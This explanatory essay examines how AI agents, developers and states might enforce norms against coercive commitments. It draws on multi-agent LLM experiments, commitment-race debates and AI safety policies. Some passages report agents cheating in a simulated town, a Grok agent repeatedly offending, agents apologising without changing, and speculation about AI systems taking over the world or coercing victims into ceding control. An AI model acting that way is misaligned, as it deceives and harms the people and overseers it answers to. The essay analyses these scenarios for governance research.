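In the last study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the town. When that organisation cheated, it allowed 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its own false reports. The other agents kept reporting even though their reports achieved nothing, so they did not free-ride in the usual sense. But nobody tried to punish the organisation for refusing to enforce the rules. No agent proposed removing any of its agents, although the rules allowed it.

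The cheating stopped working when every organisation checked the record for itself. There were no crimes or false convictions in ten runs, because the system blocked forbidden actions before they took effect. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed this system, so they have an interest in its success, but they registered their plans in advance and published the data.

### How models expect people to react

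Language models can also predict how people will respond to a violation. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) compared six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with 871 human raters on 450 everyday violations from a dataset called NormReact. They use "metanorm" for any shared expectation about how people react to violations, but they did not ask about punishing those who fail to react.

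People predicted that observers would do nothing in 22% of their answers for close friends and family, 38% for acquaintances and 60% for strangers. The models predicted more gossip and confrontation than people did. When asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, the models shifted from gossip towards confrontation, while people still favoured restraint.

These harsh predictions can be consistent with the reluctance to punish in several of the games, because predicting that someone will confront an offender is different from paying to do so. An agent that expects others to react might even have more reason to leave it to them, though Rai and colleagues did not test this.

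### Do these experiments show norms at all?

Anagnou and Salge argue that in most of these experiments, researchers tell the agents what to care about. If an agent is told to collect as many units as possible, and punishment takes units away, it is not surprising that punishment affects its behaviour. Experiments with people also supply the stakes, usually money. But they point out that researchers know a great deal about what people care about outside the laboratory, and very little about what influences a language model without a score to maximise. The prompt can matter a great deal, as it did in the signalling experiment by Cross and colleagues.

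A model may also recognise the game from its training. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not tell agents to maximise their payoffs, but their prompts used the term "public goods game", which is common in textbooks and papers. Teo found some evidence of this problem. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, as the theory of repeated games predicts. Yet it almost always contributed its usual amount when told that the current round was the last. It seems to have responded to the type of game without working out what that round required.

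Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues partly answer this objection. When they changed the payoffs and presented the game as a story, Llama-3.3-70B still cooperated and o1-mini still defected. This makes it less likely that the exact wording caused the difference between the models, although a model could also recognise the game in a story. The objection applies less to Ye and Steinhardt's marketing and chatbot environments, which are further from any textbook example, but the agents in them still had an explicit goal to pursue.

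Anagnou and Salge propose three tests for a norm. The agents' behaviour must become more alike, it must depend on their ability to reward or punish one another, and repeated runs must be able to settle on different behaviours. A researcher can run the second test by removing that ability. If the behaviour continues, and the agents never needed rewards or punishments to establish it, enforcement does not explain it. Anagnou and Salge also warn that an agent may apologise and promise to change without doing so, so its actions are better evidence than its words. The Grok agent, for example, kept offending, so the sanctions evidently took away nothing that it acted to protect.

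Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, show that similar levels of cooperation can have different causes. The study used four small models, with twelve agents playing 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. In some versions, the researchers asked agents after each round what others typically contributed and what they ought to contribute. Measuring the norm this way also strengthened it. The questions alone raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of 10, depending on the model.

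In other versions, agents rated one another, and those with poor ratings could lose partners or be excluded. Low contributors received worse ratings but raised their contributions only slightly in response. The increase was much larger when the group could also discuss what to do. Rating did not reduce an agent's payoff, and the prompts asked every agent to do it, so the agents had no reason to leave it to others.

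## A norm against coercive commitments among AI agents

In these experiments, agents could punish and report one another, but the researchers did not test whether agents would bind themselves to threats. Researchers have debated whether more capable agents would enforce a norm against coercive commitments, but recent models of AI bargaining leave out groups of enforcers. Most of what follows about second-order free-riding is therefore inferred from the models of punishment between people.

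### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo describes agents that choose purely by expected consequences as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They give in to credible threats because they ignore how a threat came about and consider only what will happen next. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, provided the other has not already done so.

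An agent counts as first if the other agent learns of its commitment while still able to choose, regardless of which one committed earlier. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before looking at what others have done, even if it does not yet know enough to commit wisely.

Reputation usually limits bullying among people. A child may refuse to hand over lunch money because giving in once would invite more demands. Kokotajlo gives reasons why this limit may be weaker for advanced AI. An AI might make a lifelong commitment by editing its code, and others might find the commitment easy to believe. It might be hard to retaliate against. Its threats might be so severe that victims give in despite the damage to their reputations, and it might not expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit a sign of weakness. A norm against coercive commitments would also depend on retaliation and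 reputation, so these are reasons to doubt it would hold.

People may already have a mild version of the norm. Kokotajlo recalls a board game in which a friend committed to making him lose if he made a certain move. Players who enjoy game theory found this normal and fun, but Kokotajlo suspects that most people would call it unsportsmanlike or even bullying.

### Would the others gang up on a bully?

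Kokotajlo was more optimistic in later comments on the same post. Bullying is attractive to an agent that expects others to give in. But if many of them have learned or evolved defences against exploitation, a bully will waste resources and get into fights, and everyone may gang up on it in advance. Kokotajlo thought that if AI systems took over the world, they would most likely argue, fight occasionally, create and enforce some norms, and end up with a stable government. Kokotajlo compared this with kidnapping, which is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it, even though most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved.

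Governments do this through a police force, which is a form of pool punishment. AI agents that ganged up on a bully without such an institution would be peer punishers, and each would prefer to leave the punishing to the others. Kokotajlo does not explain in the comments how the agents would overcome this problem.

Yudkowsky had argued in the same discussion that commitment races occur only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet a committed opponent. His example is the ultimatum game, in which two players divide $10 and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If the other player demands $6 and Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so they gain nothing by demanding more, however early they do it. If the other player demanded $9, Yudkowsky would accept with a probability just below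 5/9 and get about 56 cents on average.

This would avoid the second-order free-rider problem, because victims punish on their own behalf, without needing help from bystanders, and gain from being known to do so. But if the other player has already committed to the $6, the policy destroys the whole $10 about one time in six.

Wei Dai, who has written on decision theory, was less sure that a good solution exists, even in theory. Dai had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and did not know how to extend Yudkowsky's reasoning beyond that game. Dai wrote that perhaps everyone just tries to win the race as cleverly as possible, or mixes racing with cooperation. Yudkowsky agreed that he could not resolve a basic problem.

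Another reply, apparently by Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, criticised the defences on which Kokotajlo's optimism rests. A victim may bind itself to refuse unfair demands because conceding would weaken its position, but an exploiter can bind itself never to accept a fair division for the same reason. Refusing to concede deters a bully that adjusts to its victims, but not one that has made itself unable to adjust. Kokotajlo accepted that an agent that never gives in can still suffer harm. Both writers thought that fairer agents probably have some advantages, but neither was confident that these were enough to solve the problem.

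Dai also objected that people are bad at resisting threats. Film heroes give in to them, and governments negotiate with terrorists. AI systems that learn from people or defer to them might inherit this weakness, and would face threats unlike any in human history. Exploitation could also be worse, because human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and working, while a superintelligent one could demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and hand over control. Kokotajlo agreed that AI systems that deferred to people would handle threats about as well as people do, and considered this one of the more likely routes to a terrible conflict.

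Skill at making norms does not guarantee success here either. DiGiovanni has argued that an agent can be good at solving collective action problems in general and still handle commitment races badly.

### Twenty agents and one threat

None of these writers works out how many enforcers a norm would need, but the models of peer punishment can be applied to an example with invented numbers. In a group of 20 AI agents, an agent gains 6 from a coercive commitment because its victim gives in. Any other agent can sanction the offender, which takes 1 from the offender and 0.4 from the enforcer. With *n* enforcers, the offender ends up with 6 − *n*, so it gains if there are five enforcers, breaks even with six and loses with seven.

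Suppose ten agents are ready to sanction anyone who makes a coercive commitment. An offender would lose 4, so nobody makes one. Three of the ten can then stop being ready to sanction without anyone noticing, because seven are still enough to deter threats. After a fourth lapses, an agent has nothing to lose by trying a threat, and after a fifth, it can expect to gain. Neutral drift could cause these lapses.

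Now suppose enforcers also take 1 from each agent that fails to sanction the offender, again at a cost of 0.4. Let *m* be the number of enforcers among the 18 agents other than the offender and the agent that is deciding what to do. If this agent does nothing, it loses *m*. If it enforces, it spends 0.4 on the offender and 0.4 on each of the 18 − *m* non-enforcers. Enforcing is the better choice if

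*m* > 0.4 × (19 − *m*)

which is true when at least six others enforce.

| Other enforcers | Loss from doing nothing | Cost of enforcing |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 9 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.8 |

Seven enforcers can therefore keep one another enforcing, and seven is also, by coincidence, the number needed to deter a threat. If each sanction lowered the enforcer's payoff by 0.2, five enforcers could keep one another enforcing but could not deter a threat.

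An agent could do even better by sanctioning the offender and ignoring the non-enforcers, which would lower its payoff by only 0.4. As in the group of 21, the penalties would also have to cover failure to sanction non-enforcers.

Retaliation is a greater danger here than in most public goods games, because an agent that makes coercive threats can harm others. With six other enforcers, enforcing is better than doing nothing by only 0.8, so enforcers do better to stop if the offender can take more than that from each of them. With nine other enforcers, the offender would have to take more than 5 from each. A norm with barely enough enforcers could therefore collapse at the first serious challenge, and a few more enforcers would make it much safer.

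The penalties also do a lot of damage if many agents ignore them. With ten enforcers and nine non-enforcers, a single threat leads to a combined loss of 140. The offender loses 10, the non-enforcers lose 90 between them, and the enforcers spend 40. If all 19 enforced, the combined loss would be 26.6. Second-order penalties make sense only if nearly everyone enforces to avoid them.

### Offenders that cannot back down

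The example assumes that an agent considers the sanctions before it commits. Kokotajlo thinks it plausible that some agents will already have committed to harming anyone who does not surrender. Sanctions cannot deter these agents, so seven enforcers would lose a total of 2.8 and the victim would still face the threat.

Punishing an agent that has already made a coercive commitment can only deter agents that have not yet committed, by showing them that coercion is unprofitable. In a public goods game, a fined defector may start contributing, which makes up for part of the punisher's sacrifice. Here the only benefit is that agents make fewer threats in future. The whole group shares that benefit, so each agent is more tempted to leave enforcement to others.

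The example also has to reach other agents before they commit. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two agents that choose programs to bargain for them. Before bargaining, each can make commitments about its program, prepare by thinking or gaining new abilities, or open and close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments. An agent might close its channels to show that an early demand cannot influence it. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because the other agent might do the same.

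A coercer could undermine the norm by refusing to learn who has promised to sanction it. It might still expect some sanctions, but no particular promise could influence it. Enforcers could announce that they will not accept ignorance as an excuse, just as courts generally reject ignorance of the law as a defense. This would help only if the coercer learned of the policy before it began avoiding such information.

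*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) is more optimistic about rigid agents. It discusses acausal trade, where agents cooperate by predicting one another instead of communicating. It argues that an agent too simple to negotiate is either stupid, and so has little power, or was created by something more intelligent, which others will deal with instead. If this is right, a norm should hold creators responsible for the commitments they build into their successors, since a creator can still respond to sanctions before it builds a successor. The creators of the first such agents would be human developers, who have their own reasons to refuse to compromise.

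### When is a sanction a threat?

An agent that commits to punishing coercion is making a conditional threat, because it promises to harm another party unless that party does what it wants. Agents therefore need a way to distinguish this kind of commitment from a coercive one. Otherwise, the norm will either prohibit the commitments used to enforce it or allow any coercive agent to present its threats as enforcement.

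The debate about commitment races has not produced an agreed test for coercive commitments, but the definition suggests one. A promise is coercive if, when the target complies, the party making the promise ends up better off and the target worse off than if neither had committed to anything. The table applies this test to four promises.

| An agent promises to… | What compliance takes from the target | Result |
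|---|---|---|
| cut off a neighbour's computing power unless it hands over half | Half of its computing power | Coercive |
| sanction anyone who makes such a threat | Nothing it had before | Legitimate sanction |
| block the use of a shared resource unless it gets 60% | Depends on what each was entitled to | Unclear |
| sanction a bystander unless it helps to punish offenders | The cost of enforcing | Coercive, unless the bystander had agreed to enforce |

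The last promise is a metanorm, and the test counts against it. The bystander has threatened no one, yet the enforcers make it spend resources for their benefit. If the bystander accepted the norm and the duty to enforce it, the penalty only enforces a commitment it made. But a holdout that accepted neither could complain, like the European firms in 1982, that someone else was forcing a policy on it.

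Agents could then escape the duty by never joining. Enforcers might respond by protecting only members. Staying out would become dangerous, which would give agents a selfish reason to join and enforce. But coercers would still have victims, and success against nonmembers might make them strong enough to challenge the members.

Agents would also have to apply the test in the same way. Kokotajlo imagines an agent with a classifier, a program that detects when someone is exploiting the agent. An opponent could search for demands that exploit the agent without setting off the classifier. Kokotajlo thinks this may be manageable, because the classifier could count any sign of such a search as exploitation. An agent protecting only itself can use a private standard, but enforcers with different standards might punish one another. If the strongest agents controlled a shared classifier, they could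 use it to enforce "anything else", as Boyd and Richerson's punishers could.

### Disagreement about what is fair

Kokotajlo gives an example of how differing standards could lead to war. Two AI systems each modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and fight an all-out war, although neither meant to exploit anyone.

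These solutions are formal rules for dividing the gain from an agreement. The Nash solution picks the division with the highest product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose agents A and B have 100 units of computing power to share, and get none if they disagree. A could use all 100, but B could use only 50.

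| Solution | A's share | B's share | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 50 | 50 × 50 is the highest possible product |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 66.7 | 33.3 | Each gets two thirds of the most it could use |

If A follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, their demands add up to 116.7, and each regards the other as a bully. If they swapped standards, their demands would add up to only 83.3, leaving some unclaimed. The conflict arises when each prefers the standard that gives it more, as self-interested agents would.

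A metanorm would spread this quarrel to bystanders. Suppose A and B belong to the group of 20, and the other 18 agents split evenly between the two standards. Without a metanorm, each agent sanctions only the disputant on the other side, and the 20 sanctions cause a combined loss of 28. With a metanorm, each agent also sanctions the nine bystanders on the other side for not sanctioning an offender. The total rises to 200 sanctions and a loss of 280, although 18 of the agents had no stake in the computing power.

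One participant in the debate had seen something similar in human groups that kept retaliating against each other because they had coordinated on slightly different principles. DiGiovanni sees no reason to assume that more capable agents would agree. An equal split may be the obvious choice in a symmetric game, but an asymmetric game can have several solutions that seem fair. Agents may also have to choose their programs before they know what the others consider fair.

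Milder penalties would limit the damage. A reader of *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggested a rule for two agents that each insist on 51% of something. Under this rule, each agent destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so they lose 6% of the total instead of all of it. The second part of the penalty is necessary because without it, an agent could demand 70%, hoping to meet one that gives in, and still keep 49% if the other resisted.

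### Proving that one will punish

If the norm made threats rare, AI agents might be able to inspect one another to find out who would still punish a threat, without waiting for one or staging one. In DiGiovanni's model, a program can use information about the other agent's program, so an agent might check in advance how another would respond to a threat.

Such inspection could also end the regress. An agent that has verifiably bound itself to sanction offenders cannot later leave the sanctioning to others, so nobody needs to threaten it with second-order punishment, or to punish those who fail to carry out that threat.

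It is uncertain whether AI agents could make their commitments verifiable. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that current methods train large systems in complex environments, which may make them as hard to read as human brains. Agents trained in different ways might even understand one another less well than people do. An agent could redesign itself to be more transparent, but others would have to check that it had not first hidden something in its surroundings. DiGiovanni adds that reading an agent's code is not enough, because others must also verify that the code controls what the agent does.

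A much more powerful system might verify commitments on everyone's behalf. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that agents might more readily accept a system that only verifies than one that also punishes, because they could use it without agreeing on a set of rules. But the verifier would probably need far more computing power than the agents it examined, and even that might not be enough. Human brains are vastly larger than that of the worm *C. elegans*, yet researchers still mostly don't understand how the worm's 302 neurons produce its behaviour. The commitments would also have to be worth more to the agents than the resources the verifier required.

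A neutral verifier would make both promises and threats more credible. If it refused to certify coercive commitments, it could weaken them without any agent having to punish anyone. It could also delay each commitment for a fixed time, so that agents could discover clashes and withdraw. However, an offender could commit by some other means. Someone would then have to penalise agents that bypassed the verifier, and each agent would again prefer someone else to do it.

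Binding commitments also bring back the race to commit first. Suppose that being ready to sanction takes a little effort, such as monitoring other agents. The norm needs seven of the 20 agents to bind themselves to sanction coercion and not to practise it, and the other 13 can enjoy the protection without that effort. This creates a 20-player game of Chicken, in which each agent wants to be among the first to announce irrevocably that it will never sanction anyone. The first 13 succeed, but if a 14th does the same before it learns about the others, only six possible enforcers remain and the norm fails.

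Conditional promises would help with part of the problem. An agent could promise to sanction only if at least six others did, like the punishers in the model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, so that it never had to act alone. But such promises would not settle which seven agents do the sanctioning. The agents could instead agree that the norm takes effect only if all 20 sign. Nobody could then free-ride by staying out, but a single holdout could block the norm or demand payment for signing.

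Enforcers also have a reason to hurry, because they can deter a coercer only if they commit before it does. They may therefore fix their definition of coercion before they have thought it through or compared it with anyone else's. The two AI systems in Kokotajlo's example went to war because of hasty commitments to punish bullying. An agent might avoid this by committing early to a general principle and leaving the details for later, which DiGiovanni's model allows. Kokotajlo similarly suggests that agents could avoid thinking about what their adversaries might commit to until they have found a good way to bargain.

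### Making conflict less destructive

Some researchers focus on limiting the damage when bargaining fails. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni considers safe Pareto improvements one of the most promising ways to do this. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two AI systems could agree that if their demands clash, they will simulate a war and accept its result instead of fighting.

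Another example is a surrogate goal. An AI could give its successor a strong wish to preserve some worthless file, so that anyone threatening the successor would threaten the file instead of something valuable. If the successor refused to concede and the threatener deleted the file, little would be lost.

Agents can benefit from such arrangements without agreeing on what is fair, which is an advantage over a norm that punishes unfair demands. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, presents strategies for agents that are sufficiently transparent to one another. Each agent plausibly has its own reason to adopt these strategies, and if all of them do, each gets at least as much as it would from the efficient trade it likes least. This guarantee can be modest. In the example of the 100 units, the efficient trade that A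 likes least still gives it 50, but the one that B likes least gives it nothing, though that may still be much better for B than a war.

This work does not settle whether agents would punish a bully together. DiGiovanni's model has only two agents at a time and therefore, as he acknowledges, does not explicitly account for reputation. A program can take into account whether third parties are watching, but the third parties do not act. The model also does not assume that agents will reach an equilibrium, where each does the best it can given what the others do. Most of the theory of norms does assume an equilibrium, so that theory may be of little use for understanding agents that make irrevocable commitments before they know what to expect of one another.

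A surrogate goal also does not prevent coercion. It is meant to reduce the harm from threats that are carried out while leaving the victim about as likely to concede as before, so the threatener can still extract concessions. A norm against coercive commitments could therefore still be useful, but it would have to be narrow. Banning all binding commitments would remove the need to tell sanctions from threats, but it would also prevent agents from committing to simulated wars and surrogate goals.

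## Developers and states that hold out or do not enforce

In the 20-agent example, each agent chose for itself whether to enforce the norm. Real AI agents are mostly copies of a few companies' models, and copies of one model tend to act alike in the same situation. If a company trains its next model to ignore threats against others, every agent that moves to that model stops enforcing the norm at once, so the free rider may be the developer.

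### Five developers instead of thousands of agents

Suppose the norm holds as long as at least 30% of agents are ready to sanction coercion, and that 60% currently are. If 10,000 agents copied one another at random, neutral drift would usually take thousands of generations to bring the share below 30%. Now suppose five developers each supply 20% of the agents, and three of them train their models to sanction. The share is still 60%, but if two of those three stopped, it would fall to 20%, below the threshold. A company might stop for an ordinary commercial reason, such as complaints from customers whose agents had turned away business.

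Repair can be just as quick, because one new model can restore 20 percentage points. Outsiders can also learn about many agents by testing a few copies. But customers write their own instructions for agents, and prompts changed agents' behaviour a great deal in the experiments. A developer therefore controls its agents' usual behaviour better than each choice they make.

A large developer also has more reason to enforce than a single agent does. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a public good to provide it alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that coercion would cost developers 100 a year between them, in proportion to their shares of the agents, and that one developer could prevent it by spending 10. Enforcing alone is worthwhile if

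share of agents × 100 > 10

A developer with 20% of the agents saves 20 by enforcing, so it should enforce, while a developer with 5% saves 5 and should not. In practice, the threshold may be higher because customers would bear some of the losses.

Even a privileged group can fail to enforce. Each of the five developers gains 10 by enforcing alone but 20 if another does it. Suppose they decide independently, and each holds back with the same probability, *h*. They are indifferent between enforcing and waiting when the chance that all four others hold back is one half:

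*h*⁴ = 10/20

This makes *h* about 0.84, so the chance that nobody enforces, *h*⁵, is about 42%. If only two developers were large enough to consider enforcing, that chance would be 25%. The offender could also be one of the five. If its retaliation raised the cost of enforcing above 20, none of the others would act alone.

### What each developer saves

Developers can undermine the norm in three ways.

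| What the developer does | What it gains or saves |
|---|---|
| Its agents make coercive commitments | Whatever their victims concede |
| Its agents make none, but never sanction those that do | The computing power that sanctioning uses, and the risk of retaliation |
| It keeps dealing with violators | The revenue from them, and perhaps business that others have given up |

The developer in the second row is a non-enforcer if it has accepted the norm and a holdout if it has not. It saves about the same amount however many others enforce, while the gain in the third row can grow as more developers enforce. If a violator buys $40 million of services a year from each of four developers and three of them cut it off, the fourth keeps its $40 million and can compete for the $120 million the others gave up. If the agreed sanction is a boycott, a developer that keeps dealing with violators is also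 failing to sanction them.

### A race with voluntary commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a similar choice about safety precautions. Two developers race for a large prize. A developer that takes precautions advances at speed 1, while one that skips them advances at a higher speed, *s*, but has a probability *r* of losing everything in a disaster. Developers tend to copy whoever earns more.

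The table shows a developer's expected earnings per unit of time when *s* is 1.5, calculated here from the model. It leaves out the small income earned during the race. A value of 1 means winning the whole prize at the safe speed.

| Chance of disaster | Both take precautions | Both skip them | Only this developer skips them | Only the rival skips them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
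| 60% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0 |

Precautions are better for the pair when *r* is above 1 − 1/*s*, or 33% here. But imitation favours precautions only when *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. Between these values, developers tend to skip precautions that would benefit them both.

Han and colleagues let pairs of developers promise each other to take precautions. The promise takes effect only if both make it, and only those who break it can be punished. Each developer follows one of five strategies.

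| Strategy | Promises to take precautions? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Keeps the promise if the rival also made it, and punishes a rival that breaks it. Otherwise skips precautions |
| Second-order free rider | Yes | The same, but never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Skips precautions |
| Open risk-taker | No | Skips precautions |
| Independent | No | Takes precautions anyway |

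Open risk-takers dominated when the risk was low, punishers dominated in the lower part of the middle range, and independents dominated at higher risks. Punishment helped most when it slowed the cheat much more than the punisher. When it slowed both equally, some cheats survived.

Over-regulation occurred when developers who had promised nothing could be punished for skipping precautions. If punishment was effective and did little harm to the punisher, developers took precautions even at low risks, where both would have earned more by skipping them. Punishment by an outside institution had much the same effects. Halving the institution's penalty reduced over-regulation but also made punishment less effective at medium risks.

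The model is an easy test for enforcement because each race has only two developers, so neither can leave the punishing to a third. In the case where punishing slows the punisher much less than the cheat, the punisher's speed falls from 1 to 0.7 and the cheat's from 1.5 to 0.5, so the punisher wins the race by punishing. With five developers, the other three would share that benefit without slowing down. Han and colleagues leave promises among more than two developers for future work.

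The conclusion about over-regulation also depends on who suffers in a disaster. In the model, only the developer that took the risk loses anything. If disasters harmed the public too, risk-taking would be desirable over a smaller range of conditions, or none. A coercive commitment targets someone else, so there is less reason to exempt a developer merely because it never promised to refrain.

### Who has declined to sign

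Developers' commitments so far concern AI safety in general, so any lesson for coercive commitments is an inference. One is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, arguing that the rules stifled innovation (Kroet and Hess, 2025, *Meta won't sign EU's AI Code, but who will*). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list, but this does not show that they considered signing and refused.

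Developers that do not sign the EU's GPAI Code of Practice must still obey the AI Act, but they give up the simpler compliance and more predictable enforcement that the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) promised signatories. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. This arrangement is closer to pool punishment than to peer punishment, because the Commission enforces the rules and a signatory such as OpenAI does not have to decide whether to punish a holdout such as Meta.

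Meta and xAI joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that companies were to police themselves. The reported terms do not oblige any signatory to act against another that breaks the accord.

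There is no known case of a government or company penalising a developer or a state for failing to punish someone else's breach of an AI safety commitment. This is unsurprising, since developers have no duty under these arrangements to punish others' breaches.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Developers have also responded to possible holdouts by making some of their own safeguards conditional. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company replaced that approach in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went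 ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore lists what it plans to do regardless of its rivals, and separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry that it says it cannot commit to following alone.

An appendix lists what it will do in three situations. In the first two, "highly capable" describes models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

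| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, while it still believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
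| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises covers a close rival with weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but does not promise to. The first two promises also require clear or strong evidence about competitors. Anthropic admits it will often lack that evidence, and when it is unsure what its rivals are doing, it is free to go ahead.

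OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced a similar clause in 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This last condition limits how much OpenAI can weaken its safeguards, but it still allows a large reduction if the rival has almost none.

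Critics see such clauses as an excuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic was no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models if someone else had released one first. Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), disputed the impression that Anthropic had ever irrevocably bound itself. Earlier versions of the policy had already warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. These points can both be true, because Anthropic could always have abandoned the promise to pause but would have had to do so openly and explain why.

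These clauses resemble how the punisher in Han and colleagues' model treats developers that make no promise. They protect a careful company from losing the race, but they are a poor way to punish a careless one, because the rival faces a faster competitor and the public is exposed to two risky models instead of one. Boyd and Richerson studied punishment aimed only at offenders for the same reason.

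Developers can also hold back without waiting for others. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to develop better protections, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The delay did not penalise competitors that carried on. To penalise them, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, looks to legislation, including speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

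Amodei also describes a way to put pressure on rivals without a law. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says these companies almost always become more interested in the practice. A recruit who does this gives up almost nothing, so the second-order free-rider problem is small. But the only evidence is Amodei's recollection, and he has an interest in the conclusion. The method would also have little effect on a developer that could hire enough people who did not care about the practice.

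### Making market access depend on membership

States could put more pressure on holdouts by restricting trade with them. The economist William Nordhaus proposed this for climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of a club would cut emissions and put a uniform tariff on imports from countries outside it. In his model, no coalition making more than minimal cuts was stable without penalties, but small tariffs could sustain a large coalition making deep cuts.

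In the model, a member can gain from imposing the tariffs because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers. That gain helps with second-order free-riding, but retaliation would remove it, so Nordhaus also proposed changing trade law to forbid retaliation.

Robert Trager and colleagues suggested a comparable system for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, if their regulation met agreed standards. Certified countries could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and stop selling them specialised chips and other inputs. Certification could also require a country to impose these bans itself, which would create a metanorm. A country with safe AI companies could then lose its certification for continuing to trade with an uncertified country, so violators and non-enforcers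 would face the same penalty, as they do under the single rule in repeated games.

Whether a country joins would depend on how much of its AI companies' foreign earnings come from member countries. Suppose those companies earn $5 billion a year abroad, and meeting the standards would cost them $1 billion. If staying out means losing all their earnings in member countries, joining is worthwhile once members account for more than 20% of their foreign earnings. A club that included the United States or China might easily pass that threshold for many countries, but a club without either might not. Exclusion is also less of a threat to those two because they have large home markets.

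### The Manchester Compact

Britain faces this difficulty with the Manchester Compact, an agreement on AI safety that it wants to reach while it chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
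- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The 30 November announcement includes no penalty for states that stay out and sets no conditions on market access. Britain is instead offering other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which will also publish proposed standards. This help may attract members, but it gives them no reason to act against a state that breaks the agreement.

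Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. The Greek news site Enikos, in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), drawing on a Politico report, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" that has to overcome American reservations and Chinese ambitions. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain intends to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law. Waiting spares British developers from rules their rivals may escape, but Britain cannot yet point to its own law as an example.

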